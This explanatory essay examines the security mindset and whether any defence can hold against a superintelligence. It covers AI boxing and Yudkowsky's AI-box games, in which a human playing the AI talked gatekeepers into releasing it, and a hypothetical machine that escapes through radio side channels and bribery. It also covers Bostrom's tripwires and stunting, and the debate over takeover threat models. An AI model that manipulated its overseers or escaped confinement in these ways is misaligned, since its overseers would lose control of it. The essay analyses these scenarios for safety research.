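# The security mindset and the more capable adversary: can a defender rely on what an opponent could not do?

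## What is the security mindset?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and which assumptions its safety depends on. It is a computer security idea, but it applies equally to locks, banks and elections. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, gave the best-known account of it in *The Security Mindset* (March 2008). Writers on AI safety, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, have since applied it to machines that may become more capable than the people who build them.

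Schneier's first example is an ant farm that Uncle Milton Industries sold without the ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. Both products work as intended, but their makers assumed that people order ants for themselves and that whoever paints the valuables owns them.

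Schneier says good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail. Stated this simply, the contrast is a little unfair to engineers, as some of his readers objected at once. Bridge designers spend much of their time thinking about failure, but they seldom have to consider someone looking for a way to make the bridge fail.

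Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between defending against accidents and defending against an adversary with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect damage from noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message m by a public rule. Bob repeats the computation on whatever arrives, and a mismatch reveals the damage. Noise will hardly ever alter the message and the checksum so that they still agree. But Eve, who can intercept the message, can replace it with her own version, m′, and attach CRC(m′), which passes Bob's check. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob hold, so Eve cannot compute it for m′.

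Eve is an adversary, an agent that searches for ways to make a system do what its designer does not want. A failure that would happen by chance once in a billion years can happen today if an adversary knows how to cause it.

### A car, a surname and a thief

Schneier's essay also includes a more ordinary example. Tadayoshi Kohno, a professor at the University of Washington, taught an undergraduate course meant to instil the security mindset, and asked students to write security reviews of everyday things. One student described picking up her car from a dealership after a service. The attendant handed it over when she gave her last name. She wondered who else could have collected the car that way, whereas most customers would just have been glad of the convenience.

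Whether the dealership has a problem depends on its threat model, which is what the defender assumes the attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose the attacker is a thief who wants a car to sell, can overhear surnames in the waiting room and can act confidently at a counter, but has no accomplice on the staff. Asking for a surname is a worthless check against this thief, and asking for a numbered ticket or driving licence would work much better. If the attacker is instead a dishonest mechanic, the licence check achieves nothing, because the mechanic already has the keys.

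The attack surface is every place where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. At the dealership, it includes the service counter, the telephone, the key cabinet, the car park and whatever the firm runs on the internet. It tends to grow each time the firm adds a new convenience.

### Why the task is lopsided

The dealership has to guard all of those places, because the thief needs to find only one that is open. Schneier elsewhere compared cryptography to a chain, since a sound algorithm is useless if the program running it has a flaw or the random numbers it uses are predictable.

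In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson put figures on the imbalance between attacker and defender. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average, so a tester finds some bug about once every thousand hours. The attacker, Paddy, has a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but at the stated rates the figures should be about 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent, which is worse for the defender. Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and will still very probably miss Paddy's bug, because there are so many bugs that two testers rarely find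 the same one.

Anderson saw some ways out. If only one bug in a hundred affects security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers or a grey market for trading discoveries, but that is only a nuisance. A more promising option is to remove a whole class of bugs with a single change. For example, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might eliminate every stack overflow, a fault in which overlong input overwrites the program's own memory. Designers can also make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. These last two measures leave fewer bugs for Paddy to find, whereas more testing only helps the defender find them first. Anderson doubted that software companies would adopt a very small critical core, because it would make work harder for the application developers they wanted to attract.

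Defenders also misjudge their own work. As Schneier remarked in 1998, anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break. The novelist Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law, although Schneier, in *Schneier's Law* (2011), pointed to an older version by Charles Babbage, from 1864. The designer errs when he takes his own failure to break the cipher as evidence that nobody else will break it. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalled a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing a cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke the new version in two days.

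Large organisations do no better when they work alone. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, reported on a home-made authentication method in OSGP, a protocol for smart electricity grids. Researchers could recover its secret key with 13 queries, or with only four using a more elaborate attack. Because the encryption key was derived from the same secret, the attacks also exposed the content of the messages. Schneier's remedy for such overconfidence is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available. Even then, the evidence is still that people have failed to break something, though these people are far more skilled and have tried much harder.

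### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

If defenders cannot trust their own judgment of what an attacker might do, they should build systems that depend on that judgment as little as possible. Several old rules of the field help them do this.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. Under the one now called Kerckhoffs' principle, a system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. All the security should lie in the key, which users can replace quickly. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes that every secret is a possible point of breakage, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Designers don't have to publish their method, but as Petitcolas notes, they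 should treat it as public while creating it. Kerckhoffs thereby ruled out relying on the opponent's ignorance of how the system works.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles that engineers still cite. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse all access except what someone has expressly allowed. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

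Marcus Ranum, who wrote an early firewall product, attacked the opposite habit in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He called it "enumerating badness", which meant listing every known bad thing and blocking it. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs. Allowing only those 30 to run would have required a shorter list and stopped viruses that nobody had yet written. Ranum once persuaded an online banking client to take a similar approach. Its site answered only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and diverted the rest to a locked-down server.

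Suppose that the car dealership adds a web page where customers type a six-digit job number to see whether their car is ready. The page passes the entry to a database, and certain characters, such as an apostrophe, can turn typed text into a command that the database will execute. A programmer who works from a forbidden list blocks the apostrophe, then the semicolon, then any other characters used in recent attacks. The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard allow 95⁶ six-character entries, about 735 billion, and the programmer has to be right about all of them. The programmer also has to account for longer entries and for foreign characters that other software later converts into an apostrophe. A programmer who works from a permitted list accepts exactly six digits and rejects everything else. This leaves a million possible entries, none of which can contain a command, and the programmer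 doesn't need to know about the attacks that the rule stops.

Ordinary use also exposes mistakes in only one of the two lists. If the programmer forgets that some older job numbers have seven digits, a customer complains the same day, but no customer complains about a forgotten dangerous character, because honest customers never type it. Saltzer and Schroeder had also noticed that ordinary use does not exercise the improper routes into a system and so will not reveal them.

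A permitted list can be hard to draw up. Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list what ought to run on them. He replied that a chief technology officer should know what the technology was doing. That is a fair answer to a bank but perhaps a weaker one to a university, where people install new software every day. The list also does not prevent harm from permitted actions. For example, a thief can type in someone else's valid job number and learn when that person's car will be ready for collection.

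Ranum was equally dismissive of "penetrate and patch", the cycle of finding a hole, fixing it and looking for the next. Yudkowsky made a related point in two 2017 posts. According to the summary on the forum LessWrong, he argued that a designer could keep finding and patching flaws forever, so security requires a positive argument that the system is safe.

### Harmless failures

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Schneier's essay with *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten explained why people with the security mindset dislike the flaw in the ant story, even if a tube of unwanted ants hurts nobody. They try to remove failures that let an adversary cause something odd but not directly harmful, because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

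Felten's evidence was a story then in the news. Companies often send automatic email from a made-up address when they don't want replies, and many had chosen donotreply@donotreply.com. But the domain was real, and the replies went to its owner, Chet Faliszek, who had bought it in 2000 as a lark, according to Shostack + Friends' *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008). He received customer-service mail for a maker of barbecue grills, messages meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, and network diagrams and vulnerability data from a bank. He also received automatic "bounce" notices, some with the original message attached; Felten mentions bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

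The senders must have known that they did not own donotreply.com, so they must have assumed that stray replies to it did no harm. Felten saw two ways they could have avoided the trouble. They could have thought hard about what might be sent to that address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have decided that nothing good would come of using the address, even though it looked harmless. Felten advised, "Don't rely too much on your own cleverness", because the first way works only for people clever enough to complete the analysis, while anyone can use the second.

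Even after that case, companies kept using placeholder addresses at domains they did not own. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) described how Fiserv, a large supplier of banking software, had left the placeholder defaultinstitution.com in some of its products. Nobody had registered the domain until a researcher, Abraham Vegh, bought it for a few dollars and began to receive details of bank customers' money transfers. In 2026 another researcher, Cory Solovewicz, disclosed that the domain noreply.net had received more than 400,000 messages, with over 28,000 attachments, in a year and a half (Digital Trends, *This bizarre email flaw is leaking corporate secrets*). Spam Resource (2026), written by the owner of a similar domain, explained that people type such addresses into sign-up forms and companies do not check them, so whoever owns the domain can request a password reset and take over the account. Companies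 that need a placeholder address can safely use the ending ".invalid", which an internet standard reserved in 1999 so that nobody could ever register a name under it.

### Bounded attackers and tolerable losses

Most people who practise security do not demand perfection. Schneier, discussing the dealership, wondered about its liability and whether its insurance would cover a stolen car. If thefts are rare and the insurer pays, asking for a surname may be a sensible policy. Banks similarly treat fraud as a cost to keep within limits. Anderson cites a survey of cash machine fraud which suggests that the amount a bank spends on security matters less than who bears the loss. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks grew careless and suffered epidemics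 of fraud. The American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the point as a joke in *This World of Ours* (2014), a passage of which Schneier (2015) reprinted in *Mickens on Security*. Mickens complained that threat models in research papers are far too elaborate, when one's opponent is either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or not the Mossad. He wrote that a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against anyone else, but that nothing will stop the Mossad, whose agents will replace the victim's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. The joke leaves out the large middle ground of competent criminals, but most people and firms do behave this way, reasonably defending against the attackers they expect and giving up on the rest.

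In *The worst truism in information security*, software security engineer Alex Gaynor disputes the claim that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor holds that defenders are winning whenever an undetected attack would cost more than the assets are worth. A defender can confine each program so that an intruder has to chain several flaws together, or store passwords in a scrambled form that is less useful to a thief. Monitoring can even reverse the imbalance, because a single mistake can expose an intruder who has to stay hidden.

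This corrects Anderson's arithmetic, in which Paddy, the attacker, wins by finding one bug and nobody is watching. But it depends on estimating the attacker's abilities correctly. Gaynor warns that a defender who plans for teenagers with borrowed tools and then faces the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, will fare badly. That defender may have concluded from a rigorous calculation that the system was secure.

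### Five grounds for saying "the opponent could not do that"

Every such estimate includes a claim that the opponent cannot do something, such as afford the attack, guess the key, or reach the machine. People make these impossibility claims on very different grounds. One example is the claim that an eavesdropper cannot read a certain message.

A defender may be able to rely on a proof of what an opponent cannot do. The one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random secret key of the same length and never reuses the key. Shannon proved in 1949 that an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted message learns nothing about its content, even with unlimited computing power. The proof covers only the cipher, not side channels such as radio emissions from the machine that runs it.

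More often, the defender relies on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem takes too much computation to solve. Much everyday encryption is safe only if nobody has a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number. The evidence for this belief is that capable people have long tried to find one and failed, which is the kind of evidence Schneier asked for.

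A defender can also rely on a physical law. An eavesdropper one light-hour away cannot read a message within an hour of it being sent, whatever equipment they have, because no signal travels faster than light.

A test result gives weaker assurance. If the sender hires a team of experts to intercept the message and they have not succeeded after a month, the sender knows only that this team did not manage it in that time. The sender still has to judge how far the result applies to other attackers.

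The fifth ground is that the sender has thought about how an attack might work and cannot imagine one. Schneier's client had no better reason than this to trust the home-made cipher, and the companies that wrote donotreply.com into their emails had no better reason to think that nobody would read the replies. This ground can feel as firm as the other four to the person relying on it. The rest of the text examines the five grounds and how far each can still be relied on when the opponent is more capable than the defender.

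## Why do some AI safety writers say that nobody can secure a system against a superintelligence?

A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, is the most capable opponent anyone has proposed to defend against. The usual proposal was to run it on an isolated computer and let it act only by answering questions. The writers who doubted this would work seldom described in detail how the AI would get out. They argued that people's failure to see a way out was weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the AI would think better or faster than they did.

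### From a locked house to a leakproof world

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, argued at a NASA-sponsored symposium that confining superhuman machines is "intrinsically impractical" (Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could surround such machines with rules or physical barriers and then use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

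The prisoner in Vinge's example thinks faster than its masters but is no wiser, which he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of thought. He suggested that a dog's mind, running at very high speed, might live through a thousand years of its own time without reaching a single human insight. His argument that confinement would fail therefore assumes only that the machine is faster than its masters and that they take its advice.

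Many people were sure that they would refuse to let a boxed AI out. In 2002 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered to test them. He played the AI in a private chat channel, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper for refusing for at least two hours, with $10 at stake in the March game and $20 in the July game. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

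Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards, the AI player may say anything, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or trick the gatekeeper into releasing the AI unknowingly. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. Neither player may reveal what they said because, Yudkowsky explained, sceptics who read the conversation would only insist that they would not have fallen for it. The secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the winning argument would work on a real gatekeeper with a real machine, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

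The two games weaken the defence "I can't imagine anything that would persuade me", which is the fifth and weakest of the grounds for an impossibility claim. If a human can persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, the gatekeeper's failure to imagine it beforehand was weak evidence that it couldn't happen. However, two games cannot establish that a superintelligence could persuade every gatekeeper.

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more optimistic about confinement. In a 2009 talk, according to the blog report *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed evolving AI inside simulated worlds, which he considered the safest and most plausible route. Designers would allow "no red pills", the means by which characters in the film *The Matrix* leave their simulation. By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly leakproof world is either impossible or pointless, because a simulation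 is useless if nobody observes it, and observing it lets information out. If the AI can talk to its makers, it can offer to cure diseases or to save people who will otherwise die within days. If it can only read human texts, it can still learn enough psychology to behave in ways that lead observers to release it. The designers would have to keep information from getting in as well as out, and the design of the simulated world would reveal something about them. Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, which he thought people could probably observe for a while without giving the systems any control.

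In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered boxing along with other ways of limiting what an AI can do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists his main methods: boxing the AI, giving it incentives to cooperate, stunting its abilities or its access to information, and setting tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut it down if it does something prohibited. Stunting is hard because an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little data. According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom expected a boxed AI to get out eventually because "Human beings are not secure systems". He also wanted any controls in place before the AI became superintelligent, since imposing them afterwards might be impossible, according to a summary from the IEET, a technology think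 tank.

The science writer Brian Clegg, in a review that *Superintelligence 13* quotes, objected that Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. The question is reasonable, but somebody has to decide to shut down the power station, and the AI might talk them out of it. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded some of his gatekeepers to let him out even though they could have refused. *Superintelligence 13* raises a different concern, that boxes, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time, during which somebody less careful may build an AI without them.

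### Seven keys and no password

All these arguments depend heavily on the weakness of the people guarding the machine. In 2017, Yudkowsky made a more general argument, about how security engineers reason, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. It is a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Coral divides the security mindset into ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, and a deeper skill, which means finding the assumptions that the system's safety depends on and removing as many of them as possible. Her example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords.

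A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the password file, so he or she puts it in a protected part of the disk. The passwords are safe if the protection has no flaw and there is no other way to reach the disk. Neither is certain, and the protection code may well have more bugs than the rest, because it runs less often. The programmer could encrypt the file instead, but the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must also hold the key, and the attacker can look for the key.

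Amber thinks two hiding places must be better than one, since the attacker then has to steal both the file and the key. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven places would be better still. They would not be, because one flaw can expose all seven. To use invented numbers, if an attacker had a one in ten chance of stealing each key, and the thefts were independent, all seven would be stolen only once in ten million attempts. But an attacker who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can read the other six keys the same way. If there is a one in twenty chance that the disk has such a flaw, the attacker's chance of success is at least one in twenty, no matter how many keys there are. More keys can make things worse, because each hiding place needs its own code. If each piece of code has a one in a hundred chance of containing a flaw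 that lets an attacker read the disk, the chance that at least one of seven pieces has such a flaw is nearly 7 per cent.

Coral's solution is for the computer to store only a one-way hash of each password. A one-way hash turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to reverse the calculation. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can't log in by typing a stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again and get something different.

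Thieves can still prepare a table of common passwords' hashes and look for matches, so the computer adds a salt, a random string, to each password before hashing it. In *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines a user with the weak password "rainbow". The computer stores the salt "Q4bL" and the hash of "Q4bLrainbow", which no ready-made table is likely to contain.

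An attacker might still catch the password in the computer's memory just after the user types it, or somebody might learn to reverse the hash, which is only assumed to be hard to reverse. Coral would therefore keep the file unreadable as a second line of defence, but her main defence no longer depends on whether anyone can read the disk. She contrasts this with an amateur who applies twenty home-made ciphers in a row, trusting that they can't all be breakable. An intern at the National Security Agency, America's codebreaking agency, would break the result in an afternoon.

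Coral also has an exercise for finding hidden assumptions, although she doubts that it will work for everyone. You write down why the system is safe, then replace every statement that the attacker will fail with neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" might become two beliefs: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The second belief depends on others: that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Those figures allow about 780 billion guesses at 1.1 quadrillion possibilities, so the attacker has less than one chance in a thousand. Listing the beliefs also shows where a different opponent would matter, since it is easier to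 believe that a bored teenager will give up within a month than that a machine will.

### What a weaker reasoner cannot survey

A defender who assumes that an attacker will not do something needs a good idea of what the attacker could do. Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where the defender can't have this, because a weaker reasoner cannot survey all of an agent's options or say precisely what it can and cannot do.

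In the most familiar case, people cannot predict an opponent's every move because the opponent is better than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent less competent than humans may also surprise them, by searching among options that humans handle badly. In a small enough game, however, superior intelligence brings no advantage. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too.

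A strongly cognitively uncontainable agent has plans that people would not only fail to invent but also fail to recognise as effective if they saw them. Suppose that someone in the tenth century had to guess how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that they did not know. Even if they saw the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to cool a room. This is worse for a defender than ordinary surprise, because a human reviewer who reads the AI's plan in advance may approve it, believing that it does very little.

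Whether this can happen depends on the domain. A domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, if its options are too many and too irregularly arranged for us to search, and if its known rules do not firmly exclude the outcome. The human brain and the internet are rich domains, but tic-tac-toe on paper is not. Chess between two people in a room is much richer than chess as the rules describe it, because a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them or move a piece while they look away. Even tic-tac-toe becomes richer if the player can act outside the game. Arbital describes a machine that turns its own transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

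Yudkowsky's notes list arguments for and against strong uncontainability. One argument for it is that some domains are clearly rich and partly unknown. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same species, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe.

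But people do understand some domains well. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely, and where those rules come from, so they can say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Astronomy also provides weak evidence against powers such as faster-than-light travel, even for the most advanced agents. If such travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

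The chemical example shows that some impossibility claims hold against any opponent. But it covers only single acts, and a boxed AI would be more likely to try to influence its keepers than to try to change lead. The historical argument is also incomplete, because people in the twentieth century invented the air conditioner by drawing on a thousand years of observation and experiment, not by being cleverer than people in the tenth. An AI in a box would have to get the results of such work from somewhere.

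Yudkowsky proposed that people should assign a probability of at least 1/3 to a superintelligence being uncontainable if its options are any richer than those of a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. This figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it leaves up to a two-in-three chance that people could contain the AI. He left open how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI with no rich way to communicate, and suggested 20 and 80 per cent as possible answers. A one-in-three chance of failure may still be enough to settle a decision, since few people would board an aircraft if there were that much chance that its designers did not know what it could do.

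### Little brothers, governments and superintelligences

Elsewhere Yudkowsky is much less tentative. Schneier once divided cryptography into the kind that stops your kid sister from reading your files and the kind that stops major governments. Yudkowsky extends this division to security in general and adds a third kind, which stops superintelligences from getting what they want. He writes that this third kind is "unobtainable", and that people who did have it would find it very hard to know they had it.

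Yudkowsky tells a story in which a heavily guarded password leaks through the timing of a computer's replies, but his main reason for thinking that nobody can secure a system against a superintelligence is the size of the gap in intelligence. Even against governments, defenders can only make attacks more expensive. With great effort, they can make it so expensive to read their files over the internet that a government has to send a burglar instead. This works because the attackers are human too, and because a large profession has spent decades testing the tools. If the gap were more like that between a mouse and a human, Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect the same result. He thinks it extremely likely that any such AI could manipulate the people it can show information to, because human brains are complicated, poorly understood and come with no security guarantees.

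"Unobtainable" is stronger than the rest of his text supports. He goes on to say that such security, if people could get it at all, would mean limiting the set-theory machine to 20 bits of output at controlled times. Twenty bits allow about a million different messages, roughly as many as the six-digit job numbers that the car dealership's web page accepts. Even then he would not be sure the machine was secure, because the hardware gives off radio waves and the designers may have missed some other side channel.

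### The argument step by step

The argument also depends on what kind of claim "this is secure" is. Yudkowsky compares it with building a bridge, using the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") in spirit if not on the page. A bridge builder has to find one design d that stands up:

∃d: d stands.

A security designer has to find one design against which every attack a fails:

∃d ∀a: a fails against d.

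His metaphor is loose, since a bridge also has to stand in every likely wind, but engineers can measure the wind. The attacks a system faces depend on what its opponent can think of. A more capable opponent can think of more attacks, so a design that is secure against one opponent can be hopeless against another.

Put together from these texts, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. A system is secure against an opponent only if every attack that the opponent could devise and carry out would fail.
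2. People can know this only by examining all those attacks, or by showing from the known rules of the domain that none could succeed.
3. A superintelligence could devise attacks that people would neither invent nor recognise, so they cannot examine them all.
4. A useful AI deals with people and with the physical world, where the known rules do not firmly exclude a successful attack.
5. So nobody can know that a useful system is secure against a superintelligence.
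6. Most systems that their designers thought secure have turned out to have flaws.
7. A superintelligence that wanted to get past a defence would find the flaw.
8. So it would probably defeat any useful system that people built to hold it.

These writers often treat three conclusions as interchangeable. The strongest is that security against a superintelligence is impossible. It depends on every claim in the list, including that designs have flaws and that the AI could find them. Those two claims generalise from the record of human designers and attackers, so they show at most that security is very unlikely. A cleverer attacker does not turn evidence that most designs have flaws into evidence that all do.

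The first four premises are enough to support a more modest conclusion, that such security may exist but people could not know they had it. The possibility is little help to anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on, because they have to act on what they know. The premise about people and the physical world is the most open to attack, because it does not apply to a very narrow machine whose few possible outputs people can list.

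The last conclusion is that relying on such security is needless, because people choose what to build. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky borrows a line about nuclear war, "The winning move is not to play." This is design advice, and it could be sound even if a perfect box were available. In MIRI's dialogue he recalls an acquaintance who thought an AI was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight, while nobody was watching. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess, and that the system should pause after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, so that it would be safe however fast it improved. More broadly, he says that nobody should run a search for ways to hurt them and count on it finding none, and he proposes asking whether a design would still be safe if the AI were all-powerful.

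Unlike the numbered list, this advice depends on designers knowing how to build an AI that does not want to harm them. If they don't know how, telling them to rely on its good intentions is no more helpful than telling them to rely on the box.

### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky now thinks that developers don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that developers grow present AI systems more than they design them, and cannot give them reliably benign goals by current methods. The advice has changed from choosing a safe design to not building a superintelligence until people know how to make one safe.

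According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the older argument that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, only that it would. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish, whose moves a spectator cannot predict (a hard call), though the spectator can predict that it will beat any human (an easy call). They also say that even an AI no cleverer than a moderately brilliant human would win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. This argument resembles Vinge's example of the prisoner.

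The comparison with Stockfish is a reply to people who demand a detailed story of how the AI would win before they will worry. It is weaker evidence that the AI would win. We can predict that Stockfish would beat a person because computers and people have played many games under fixed rules, with equal pieces on each side. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and the two would not start with equal resources.

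### Is the deeper skill real?

Some readers of the 2017 dialogue objected to Coral's suggestion that many bright programmers will never acquire the deeper half of the security mindset. One reader, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, found the evidence thin. The exam marks had a single peak, but there should have been two if people either have the skill or lack it. The best evidence in the dialogue was Schneier's remark that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, and he made it while introducing Kohno's course, which tried to teach the mindset. The reader suspected that paranoia comes in degrees and that most companies have too little of even the ordinary sort. At one of the reader's former employers, attackers compromised a website in a way that engineers could have prevented by searching their code for a single unsafe command.

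Coral partly concedes the point in advance, since she allows that real categories are fuzzy and says she is guessing when she attributes good and bad password rules to different kinds of thinking. The reader is probably right that Yudkowsky had little evidence of a rare talent, although one set of exam marks is not much evidence against it either. The argument about superintelligence does not require such a talent, because it relies on the difference between hiding seven keys and storing no password, which most people can follow once somebody explains it.

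In comments on the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, other readers asked whether so much caution is worthwhile. Coral says in that dialogue that building a novel system securely takes at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less. One reader, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, replied that banks sensibly tolerate small fraud losses because they think a hundredfold increase is unlikely. Coral had already agreed that lax security can be the right choice for software that does no great damage when it fails. The disagreement is therefore about how much damage a failure would do, and a bank can recover from a year of heavy losses.

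Another reader suggested building an isolated copy of the system and paying people to break it. This would test the design against real attackers, but they are human, so their failure would be weak evidence that the system could withstand a more capable attacker.

### Can anything count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and their critics say that its work will destroy the world. In November 2025 they answered with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that also predicts something about the weaker AI systems that people can already study. They argue that a theory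 is in practice unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and its proponents can reconcile it with any behaviour seen before then.

Much of their essay concerns what AI systems want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

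Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after, and say that any safety method has to be tested before that point and then work immediately after it. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect so sharp a line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can watch for problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you enslave young dragons, it makes little difference how slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter.

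One defender of the book replied in the comments on the essay that a risk can follow logically from the nature of a future system, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The defender is right but concedes part of the complaint, because the evidence would then arrive too late to be useful. Another commenter thought the dispute about alien motives was irrelevant, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, simply by wanting different things from everyone else.

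That comment comes closer to the security argument, which is mainly about ability and can be tested on weaker systems. If the argument is right, stronger attackers should keep finding ways into systems that weaker experts had examined and believed secure, and some of those ways should surprise the experts even in hindsight. Complicated systems that hold as attackers improve would be evidence against it. A long middle range of AI systems, which Barnett and his co-authors expect, would provide many such tests. Each would teach defenders about the attacks that current systems can find, but less about those that only the next systems will find. How much less depends on the gap in ability between successive systems, which people can measure.

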